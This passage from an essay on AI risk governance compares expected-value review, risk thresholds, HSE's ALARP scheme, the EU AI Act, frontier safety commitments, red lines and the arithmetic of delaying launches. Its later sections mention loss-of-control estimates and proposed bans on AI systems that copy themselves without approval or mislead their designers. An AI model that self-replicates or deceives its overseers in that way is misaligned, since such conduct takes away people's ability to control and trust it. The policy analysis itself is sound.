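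The study's early scenario didn't happen. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies instead ran fleets of driverless taxis in a few cities. Waymo, which operates one of these fleets, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Outsiders can check the crash reports behind these figures, but the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

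Waymo's distance is roughly a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. If its figures are right, driverless cars became very safe without widespread use, so releasing them cautiously, city by city, lost less learning than the model assumed. The same figures also imply that holding such cars back does more harm today, because a car that is 95% safer prevents far more harm per mile than one that is 10% safer. A reviewer who re-examines the evidence in each period can take account of both facts, but a rule written in 2017 could not have, whether it favored safety or speed.

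Kalra herself thought companies should release the cars when their driving was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life.

### Objections from the road

Adding up lives assumes that someone can tell whether a new car is safer than a human driver. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a RAND press release, cites the institute's earlier finding that proving this by road testing before release would take decades or longer. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make a similar point about the first years after release. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, so one would expect fewer than four deaths if humans had driven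 all of Waymo's miles to date. That is too few to compare death rates firmly, though injuries are common enough to compare.

The average driver is also an awkward standard. National crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so Goodall (2021) describes a car that merely matches them as "somewhere between drunk and sober". Risk depends on the road too, and in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest. New cars also have automatic emergency braking, which many older ones lack. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is 10% safer than average only because of its brakes, while its software drives less safely than a person would. The fleet's overall safety record would look like a success for automation, and they call this a "risk subsidy".

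Koopman and Widen's moral objection concerns who gets hurt. A technology can halve road deaths while every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Early release can also expose today's road users to extra danger, without asking them, to make future road users safer. Koopman and Widen still require a lower total of harm, but they add other conditions, such as no shift of risk onto vulnerable people and no negligent driving by the computer.

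Supporters of case-by-case evaluation can accept most of these objections, which succeed only against a review that only compares two totals. A reviewer can count pedestrian deaths separately from passenger deaths and refuse to approve a car that reduces one by increasing the other. Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point so far, with 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

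Cars are also an unusually easy case, because human drivers' record provides a baseline and the benefit and the harm are both measured in lives. An agent that manages a company's purchasing has no such record, and people disagree about whether anyone can measure its risks.

### One rule for unlike systems

The second argument for judging cases separately is that autonomous systems differ too much for one rule to suit them all. Their mistakes vary in how much harm they can do, how many people they reach, and whether anyone can undo them. For example, a company might require a person to approve every action that spends money. That rule would stop an agent from reordering printer paper by itself, which protects nobody, but would let it delete ten years of hospital records, because deleting them spends no money.

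A more careful rule would avoid both mistakes, so the question is when one is worth writing. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of giving a law its content. A rule, like a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, sets out beforehand what people may do. Under a standard, like "drive with reasonable care", a court decides afterwards what the law required. Rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to obey them and every court that applies them has to work out the answer.

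In a hypothetical example, writing a good rule for one type of agent takes 1,000 hours of expert work, and writing a standard takes 100. Applying the rule then takes 2 hours per project, and applying the standard takes 32. The rule takes 900 more hours to write but saves 30 hours on each project, so judging each project separately under the standard takes less work overall when there are fewer than 30 projects of that type. The case for individual judgement is therefore strongest where projects are rare or unlike one another.

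Judging each case is also better where rules go out of date quickly. If developers build ten agents of one type each year and new technology makes the rule for them obsolete after two years, the rule covers only twenty projects, too few to justify the work of writing it. This seems to apply more to frontier AI than to office software, since a company may train only a few of its largest models before the methods change.

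Besides the cost of writing and applying the law, it matters whether people can follow it. They can follow a rule more reliably if they can easily find out what it requires, whereas a standard gets its content only after they have acted. A developer who guesses wrongly about a standard may do harm that a clear rule would have prevented, and a later judgment cannot always undo it. Review before release avoids part of this problem, because the expert decides before the public is exposed. But the developer has already spent the money to build the system, which makes a refusal harder for both sides.

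Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed law. A rule can set different requirements for different categories, such as paper orders and hospital records. The complaint that a single rule is too strict for some systems and too lax for others is therefore an objection to simple rules. It supports individual review only where a detailed rule would cost too much to write or would soon be wrong.

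### Considerations that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a deeper reason to distrust general rules. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends moral particularism, the view that right action does not depend on a supply of general principles. His main premise is that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you learn that he stole it from a library.

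The same is true of the features people cite in favour of caution about AI. Acting without a person's approval counts against an agent that transfers money, but it makes an emergency brake safe, because asking the driver would take too long. Reliability usually counts in favour of releasing a system, but it makes an agent for defrauding pensioners more harmful. A rule that gives autonomy or reliability a fixed value will therefore give the wrong answer in some cases, however carefully its writers choose the value.

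This argument leaves room for fixed principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have replied that a principle can include its own exceptions. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it" is still a principle, even though borrowing something counts as a reason to return it in some situations and not in others. A detailed rule for agents could likewise restrict autonomous payments and permit autonomous braking. Dancy also allows that some considerations may always count the same way, and the death of an innocent bystander is a plausible example. Someone can give preventing deaths a fixed priority and still agree with Dancy about nearly everything else.

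Particularism also doesn't support the RAND study's calculations, because fixed weights in a cost-benefit formula are general principles too. It supports the judgement of experienced people who look at a whole situation. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that nobody could predict what a thoroughgoing particularist would do, and that people need to rely on one another. Particularists answer that we already trust friends whose principles we couldn't list, because we have seen them act well. This answer works less well for companies, because people who live near a data centre or whose bank uses an agent don't know the AI's developer as they know a friend, and a published rule is one of the few things they can hold it to.

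### Reviews that the law already requires

Laws on genetic modification and on medicines already require individual assessment by experts, and they show what a serious version of it looks like.

European Union Directive 2001/18/EC governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Before a release, the applicant must carry out an environmental risk assessment "case by case", meaning that the information needed depends on the organism, its intended use and the environment that will receive it. The assessor identifies traits of the organism that could cause harm. For each trait, the assessor estimates the risk from how serious and how likely the harm would be, and plans measures to manage it. The assessor then judges the overall risk. A national authority checks the assessment. Other member states can object before an organism goes on the market, and an unresolved objection moves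 the decision to the European level. Consent lasts no more than ten years, and the holder must monitor the effects.

The directive also requires developers to reduce containment and enlarge the release gradually, taking each step only if the results of the previous one support it. An AI developer could similarly move an agent from a sealed test environment to a few supervised users and then to the public, with an outside reviewer at each step.

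This procedure assesses each case for harm to health and the environment, without weighing benefits against risks, and the directive tells governments to apply the precautionary principle. A higher yield therefore cannot offset a serious danger. The directive is a working example of individual review that gives safety very heavy weight, though Taleb and colleagues would still forbid the crops.

In the United States, a company tests a new drug on progressively larger groups of people and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewers then decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. They may approve a cancer drug that makes most patients ill and refuse a headache pill with the same side effects.

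A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in many countries from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It stayed off the American market because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested that slow approval was killing patients, and in 1992 the FDA introduced a faster route that lets companies win approval with early signs of benefit, which they must confirm afterwards.

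A review that stops more harmful agents usually delays more good ones too. Suppose 100 agents await approval and 10 of them are harmful. A quick review catches 8 of the harmful agents and wrongly holds up 9 of the 90 good ones. A stricter review catches 9 and holds up 27. Whether it is worth delaying 18 more good agents to stop one more harmful one depends on how much damage a harmful agent does and how much people lose by waiting for a good one. The quick review may be better for office assistants, but the strict one is almost certainly better for agents that set drug doses.

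Approving a bad drug is a more visible error than delaying a good one. Victims of a bad drug can name it and sue, while people who die before a good one arrives rarely learn that it would have saved them. Critics of drug regulators conclude that officials lean towards delay because they fear blame. An AI company is likely to lean towards release, since it loses revenue from every month of delay and bears only part of the harm from a bad release. The drug precedent therefore supports review by an independent agency much better than it supports a company's review of its own projects.

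### Comparing unlike things

Critics of case-by-case review object that the harms and benefits it compares often have no common measure. The RAND researchers could measure both in lives, but a reviewer of an agent that screens job applicants has to weigh a faster search against the unfair rejection of some applicants, and no single unit covers both.

Supporters reply that people often compare such things without a common unit. A doctor and a patient can decide that an extra year of life isn't worth the pain of a treatment, and reviewers can compare a new project with earlier ones they judged clearly acceptable or clearly wrong. Setting a risk threshold involves the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much benefit to give up for how much safety. Lexical priority avoids it, but only by giving the benefits no weight whenever safety is at stake.

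The reply succeeds against the claim that comparison is impossible, but a practical problem remains. Two reasonable reviewers may give opposite answers about the same project, and neither can show the other a mistake. Developers then cannot easily predict from past decisions what the next reviewer will accept, and they have a reason to look for the most sympathetic reviewer.

### Who the experts depend on

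Expert oversight also requires experts who can refuse approval without harming their own interests. Under the genetic modification directive, the applicant prepares the risk assessment that the authority reviews. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund a large part of the FDA's reviews. In AI, many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, or used to. Even careful research can have ties to interested parties. The RAND article on driverless cars discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company, and states that neither he nor his companies influenced the peer-reviewed study.

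The developer usually also knows better than the reviewer what a safeguard would cost. If the reviewer weighs that cost in each case, the developer gains by exaggerating it. Under a rule that applies to everyone, an individual firm gains less by exaggerating.

Reviewers also have their own habits of reasoning. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, and most relied mainly on one way of reasoning across quite different dilemmas. The sample is too small to establish much, and the subjects were not official reviewers. But if the pattern is general, the verdict on a case will depend partly on who judges it.

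Supporters of case-by-case review answer that industry also influences the people who write rules, and that governments can pay reviewers from public funds, make them disclose their interests and publish their reasons, and let outsiders appeal. These measures help, and drug regulators do refuse drugs even though drug companies pay them fees. But reviewers have to resist pressure in hundreds of decisions, many of them too technical to attract attention, whereas a rule goes through one public argument, which opponents can prepare for. The approach therefore needs reviewers who are independent of the developer, because judgements by people who answer to the developer deserve little trust, and competition between developers makes those judgements worse.

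### Many acceptable decisions

The hardest objection to weighing each case is that decisions can each be acceptable and still add up to a result that nobody would accept. This objection fails when the harms are separate and repairable and each project's benefits exceed its expected harms, because the total benefit then also exceeds the total harm. If one office agent is useful enough to justify losing a few documents a year, a hundred such agents are worth using too.

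The objection does succeed when harms reinforce one another. Suppose many agents connect to the same payment network, each brings a benefit of 20, and their total expected harm is half the square of their number, because each new agent can interfere with all the others.

| Agents approved | Total benefit | Total expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
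| 40 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | −600 |

A reviewer who examines each agent as if it were the only one sees a benefit of 20 and a harm of 0.5 every time, and approves all sixty. If the reviewer instead counts the agents already approved, the twentieth adds 19.5 to the total harm and the twenty-first adds 20.5, so the reviewer stops at twenty, where the net benefit is largest.

Supporters of individual review can fairly say that only the first reviewer has made a mistake, and that a proper assessment includes what other systems are already doing. The genetic modification directive, for example, requires assessors to consider cumulative long-term effects, including interactions with other modified organisms. But the reviewer then refuses the twenty-first agent because of its place in the queue rather than its merits, since it may be identical to the first. Someone must also know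 the total number of agents approved. If five countries or five companies each keep their own count and stop at twenty, they approve a hundred agents between them, with a benefit of 2,000 and an expected harm of 5,000.

Counting the other releases does not help when the risk is ruin. In the earlier example of fifty releases, each with a 1% chance of ruin, a reviewer who goes by expected value approves every one, even knowing everything about the other forty-nine. Someone has to limit the total risk and refuse projects that would exceed the limit, even those with high expected value. Reviewers can't set that limit case by case, because each can reasonably say that their project adds only 1%.

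## Rules that set a limit and weigh below it

A regulator can set a risk threshold, forbid projects above it, and weigh benefits against risks for the rest. Britain has regulated dangerous workplaces this way for decades, and the European Union's AI law and AI companies' own safety promises have a similar structure.

### Duties that give way in an emergency

Threshold deontology is a related compromise in moral philosophy. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Immanuel Kant allowed no exceptions to duties to avoid such acts, and endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes, think a duty binds only until keeping it would be disastrous enough. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, torturing an innocent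 person is wrong when it would save two others but permissible when it would save a thousand.

An AI developer might have a duty not to expose the public to a serious risk unless doing so would save at least 10,000 lives. The developer could not then skip safety tests to release a medical agent early, even if the agent would save 500 people and skipping the tests would probably kill fewer. But the developer could skip them to release the only defence against an attack that would kill 50,000.

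Under a risk limit, people weigh small dangers against the benefits and refuse large ones, while under threshold deontology they keep the duty in ordinary cases and weigh the consequences in emergencies. The two ideas complement each other. Almost everything anyone builds puts somebody at some risk, so a developer with a duty not to endanger the public has to know how much risk breaches that duty and what could excuse a breach.

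Both kinds of line face the objection that they are arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney discusses the common proposal that people may act if they think they are sufficiently unlikely to be violating a duty, and asks where the cut-off comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same problem for stakes, since it is hard to explain why a threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. People can also exploit these lines. If 999 people are in danger and the threshold is a thousand, someone could apparently make a killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. A developer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per project could get around it by splitting a project with a risk of 1 in 600 into two with risks of 1 in 1,200 each.

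Defenders can reply that every public line is a little arbitrary. There is no deep reason to set the voting age at 18 rather than 17 or 19, but that doesn't mean six-year-olds should vote. This reply works when people roughly agree on the range and only need to pick a point in it, but it doesn't help when they disagree about whether the limit should be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

A threshold that varies with the stakes avoids sharp jumps, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it may amount to weighing consequences with extra weight on one's own wrongdoing. A rule that lets a developer accept a chance of harm up to the benefit divided by ten times the loss gives the same verdicts as multiplying the expected loss by ten and comparing it with the benefit. Under either rule, project C again passes if its benefit rises to 20,000. A limit differs from a heavy weight only if it stays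 fixed as the benefits grow.

### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its "tolerability of risk" scheme for all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE first wrote the scheme for nuclear power stations, after a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. He had called for guidelines on tolerable risk that the public, experts and Parliament could debate.

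HSE saw faults in each simpler approach. Regulators who only set limits often have to assume unrealistic worst cases, so they overestimate risks. Those who only compare costs with benefits set no upper bound on risk. If regulators demanded the best technology everywhere, furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. The scheme applies a limit to the highest risks and mainly compares costs with benefits below it.

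| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Assess the risk, reduce it as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

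The public limit covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be read with common sense. It justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with the everyday risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but HSE points out that it saves many more lives by providing light, heat and life-support machines.

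Limits on the risk to one person work badly for disasters. An AI system with a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would expose each person to half the public limit, so it would fall in the tolerable band. HSE has a separate criterion for major industrial sites, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. One way to extend this to larger disasters is to hold the expected number of deaths at 0.01 a year, which would require an accident that killed eight billion people to be rarer than 1 in 800 billion a year. The extension is only an illustration, because HSE meant its figure for places such as chemical works, but it gives a limit 80 million times stricter than the limit on individual risk.

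### When a safety measure costs too much

In the tolerable band, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's definition from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Under that definition, the operator compares the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. An operator may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than the reduction in risk is worth.

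HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Even a worker certain to die in an explosion would face only a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in one each year. That falls in the tolerable band, so the operator has to compare costs with benefits.

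HSE values each death prevented at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and each injury at a smaller amount that depends on its severity. Multiplying the casualties by these values, by the yearly chance of an explosion and by 25 years gives an estimated benefit of £9,283 for removing the danger completely, of which £6,684 is for preventing deaths. Because the accident would be severe, HSE multiplies this benefit by up to ten, so the operator might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

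With a factor of ten, the operator has to install a £60,000 safety system even though it costs more than six times its benefit and so fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator can refuse a £400,000 system, which costs 43 times its benefit. A £150,000 system, which costs 16 times its benefit, is harder to judge. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a result this close to ten is weak grounds for refusing. HSE also forbids operators to use such a calculation to justify an intolerable risk.

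Under the checklist, an operator may count the production it loses while installing a safety measure. If it will produce the same goods later, it may count little more than the interest on the postponed income. It may not count costs that fall on other people. An AI developer under the same rules could count its own lost sales but not the effect on patients who would wait longer for a medical agent. Excluding such effects would give safety an advantage beyond the factor of ten.

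### The same structure in AI rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices and allows "high-risk" uses if the provider meets certain requirements. The banned practices include exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way that causes serious harm, and recognising emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Their providers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible through design, and judge whether the remaining ("residual") risk is acceptable. For most other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties or none.

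The ban depends on the kind of practice, whereas HSE's limit depends on the amount of risk. Like HSE's limit, the ban has exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for abduction victims or to prevent a terrorist attack, subject to safeguards. In the managed class, the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. The provider decides first, with help from technical standards and, for some systems, an outside assessor. "Technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it doesn't mention cost, but a provider can still stop reducing the risk once it judges what remains acceptable.

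The EU AI Act doesn't ban an agent for being autonomous. A coding agent is lightly regulated unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose, but developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help these developers comply, commit to writing down in advance what level of risk they will accept and to proceeding only if the model meets that standard.

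Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless it reduced them. It promises to check how close its models are to those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it can't keep below them.

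A company that crosses one of these thresholds usually has to add safeguards rather than stop. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model that could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon reaches the "High" threshold, but OpenAI may still release it with strong enough safeguards. Similarly, an operator in HSE's top band may continue if it can bring the risk down. But HSE is a public regulator whose figures apply to everyone, while each company that signed at Seoul chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and can later rewrite them, as some have.

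### Numbers and red lines

Most companies define thresholds by what a model can do, because they can test that more easily than they can estimate the harm that would follow. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare these capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since risk is what people care about, but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and rely mainly on those when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a larger role if risk estimates improve.

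Other industries already use numerical limits. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. For AI, the physicist Max Tegmark and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed in 2025 that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of an extremely capable system. It is named after Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and, according to the novelist Pearl Buck, would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Physicists could use known nuclear reactions to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no such established theory exists for loss of control, so a Compton constant would depend heavily on its assumptions.

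A red line is something AI must never do, so applying it doesn't require estimating probabilities. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also opposed systems that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently mislead their designers about whether they could cross the other lines. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, but AI researchers are divided about such bans.

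Red lines are easier to announce than to apply. Many ordinary agents start copies of themselves to divide up a long task. If the user approved the task but not each copy, someone has to decide whether the agent has crossed a red line against copying itself without approval. In a 2026 statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues still list "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as something researchers need to define. They also ask for practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risks, two years after companies in Seoul agreed to set their own thresholds.

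### Who sets the limit, how high, and on what evidence

Combining a limit with weighing settles part of the dispute. Someone who puts safety first can accept that harmless agents need no special rule, and a supporter of case-by-case judgement can accept that no commercial benefit justifies a large chance of catastrophe. Much of the remaining dispute is about where to set the limit, and there the two sides can disagree as widely as before. A limit of 1 in 50 on the chance of harm allows all three invented projects, as a reviewer who goes by expected value would. A limit of 1 in 1,000 blocks C, and one of 1 in 5,000 blocks B as well. A limit of 1 in 20,000 blocks all three, as lexical priority did.

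Experts cannot work out where to set the limit by studying the technology alone, because the answer depends on how much benefit people will give up for safety. HSE's criterion for accidents with many deaths shows one way to decide. HSE based it on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the installations, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Elected politicians thus made the value judgement about one place, and HSE turned it into a general figure. AI companies have mostly set their limits without any comparable public decision, though they profit from a high limit. Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds.

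Applying a limit also requires evidence about which side of it a project falls on. If one team puts C's chance of harm at 1 in 500 and another at 1 in 2,000, C is over a limit of 1 in 1,000 by the first estimate and under it by the second, even if both teams accept the limit. HSE becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, especially where harm would be irreversible, and sometimes gives more attention to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it is. This favours safety, but people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about how strictly to apply the same limit.

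### Complaints from both sides

People who want faster progress complain that regulators keep tightening such schemes. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that this has happened to British nuclear power, where ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet". The nuclear regulator combined HSE's figure of one in a million with the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to cancer risk, and arrived at a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a reactor. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural and medical sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The regulator meant the target as the point where its inspectors could stop asking for more, but the taskforce found that companies and inspectors treat it as a goal. In 2006 the regulator lowered some dose targets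 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had barely changed.

The same could happen in AI. If each improvement in containment at the richest company became the standard for everyone, small developers would spend more each year on agents that had become no more dangerous. The taskforce recommends replacing the test of gross disproportion with a plain test of proportionality that also considers whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity. It wants the government, rather than regulators, to define tolerable risk. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepts the taskforce's diagnosis, though according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?*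 (2026), question how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence.

Someone who puts safety first would instead object that the limit does too little. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about one British construction worker in 21,438 died at work, less than a twentieth of the rate the limit allowed. Employers dealt with most everyday hazards by following established good practice, so the limit affected few decisions, and the exception for special reasons weakened it further. HSE explains that it set these limits for the activities that are hardest to control and that most industries do much better. That is a fair defence of a backstop, but an AI developer could stay only just below a similar limit and still cite compliance as proof of safety.

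A limit on each project also doesn't limit the total risk, which was the problem with the fifty releases. For Britain's nuclear defence and decommissioning work, the taskforce proposes setting the acceptable risk for the whole programme first and then dividing it among the parts. If AI had a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, shared equally among twenty developers, each would get about 1 in 200,000. A twenty-first developer could start work only if the others gave up part of their shares, and no authority can make companies in different countries do so.

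## The case for speed, and what a delay costs or buys

Risk limits and case-by-case reviews take time, and some people think the delay does more harm than the precautions prevent. They would let developers go ahead unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Whether they are right depends largely on what people lose during a delay and how much safer the delay makes the system.

### The argument for going faster

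Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which hopes to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, proposed a "proactionary principle" to oppose the precautionary principle. More's principle starts from the claim that "people's freedom to innovate technologically is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the available science rather than popular fear, count the opportunities the restriction would close off, and keep the restriction in proportion to the likely harm.

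Most of this is ordinary weighing of benefits against drawbacks. It puts speed first because More places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, whereas the Wingspread statement places it on those who want to introduce one. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it often is with new AI. More's default is reasonable for harms that people can notice and repair, because early mistakes then provide the evidence for a restriction, but it works badly for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

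The American investor Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Some who want AI to slow down agree that delay can kill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The driverless-car study also found that waiting would lead to more deaths.

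Still, "any" is too strong, because a developer can hold back an agent that writes its own code without holding back software that finds tumours in X-rays. New medicines also have to pass clinical trials, so if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a pause in AI research may delay cures by less than the length of the pause. Andreessen's sentence also leaves out the deaths that a rushed system might cause.

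Another argument for speed is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, had argued in late 2025 that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead. Most AI developers use Nvidia's chips, so Huang profits from a race, though that doesn't make him wrong. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He says that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

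The argument for beating a rival is stronger if the rival is more careless, though winning is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built. Suppose a delay would cut the leading developer's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but a rival with a 40% risk might then finish first. If the chance of that is 30%, the overall risk is 19%, so the delay barely helps. If the chance is 40%, the overall risk is 22%, and the delay makes things worse. The value of a delay therefore depends on whether rivals would slow down too.

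People who want advanced AI soon may have reason to slow down now. The tagline of Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from a military saying about how rushing loses time. OpenAI's delays after the Hugging Face incident fit that pattern. If six months of testing would prevent a two-year shutdown, the testing saves time on average when the chance of that shutdown is above one in four. The argument doesn't hold when a rushed launch is likely enough to go smoothly.

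### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose people can launch a powerful AI system now or after T years of safety work. A successful launch now would bring H years of benefit, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. If p is the chance of catastrophe now and q is the chance after the delay, people should wait if:

(1 − q) × (H − T) > (1 − p) × H

This rearranges to (p − q) × H > (1 − q) × T. When q is small, the right-hand side is close to T, which gives a rule of thumb:

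**cut in risk × H > T**

The rule leaves out discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones. The table applies it to a two-year delay.

| Whose benefits count | H in years | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 10 years left to live | 10 | 20 percentage points |
| A typical person alive today | 40 | 5 points |
| People over the next 1,000 years | 1,000 | 0.2 points |
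| People over the next million years | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 points |

When H is 40, a two-year delay is justified only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 5 percentage points, so no safety work can justify it if the risk is only 4%. When H is a million, cutting the same risk by 2 points would justify waiting 20,000 years. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a system is and how much testing would help, but disagree about whether to delay it because only one of them counts future generations.

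The rule leaves out the value of the lives people already have before the launch, which a catastrophe would also take. If AI would make each year of life a quarter better, a person loses the equivalent of half an ordinary year in a two-year delay, and 40 improved years, worth 50 ordinary ones, in a catastrophe. The cut in catastrophe risk needed to justify the delay therefore drops from 5 percentage points to 1. The case for speed is strongest when AI would transform people's lives rather than modestly improve them.

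### Counting everyone who might live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the largest possible H in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that 10 billion people could live around each. On these figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. Taken alone, this seems to favour the greatest possible speed.

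Bostrom concluded the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay or hasten settlement only by years or decades. An existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, threatens the entire future. He calculated that reducing such risks by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The break-even rule gives the same figure if H is a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million. His advice to utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, was "Minimize existential risk!"

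He thus reached an almost absolute priority for safety by weighing gains and losses, without calling safety a protected value. Unlike lexical priority, his view still makes some delays too long. If H is a billion years, cutting the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point justifies waiting 100,000 years but not a million. Like the narrowed rule against ruin, his view leaves decisions about everyday agents to the ordinary weighing of gains and losses.

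The conclusion depends on treating the absence of possible happy people as a loss. Many philosophers deny that it is one, because nobody exists to suffer it. The conclusion also depends on giving future benefits full weight. If each year's benefits count for 1% less than the previous year's, an endless future is worth only about 100 of today's years, and a two-year delay must cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, rather than 0.0002, to be worthwhile.

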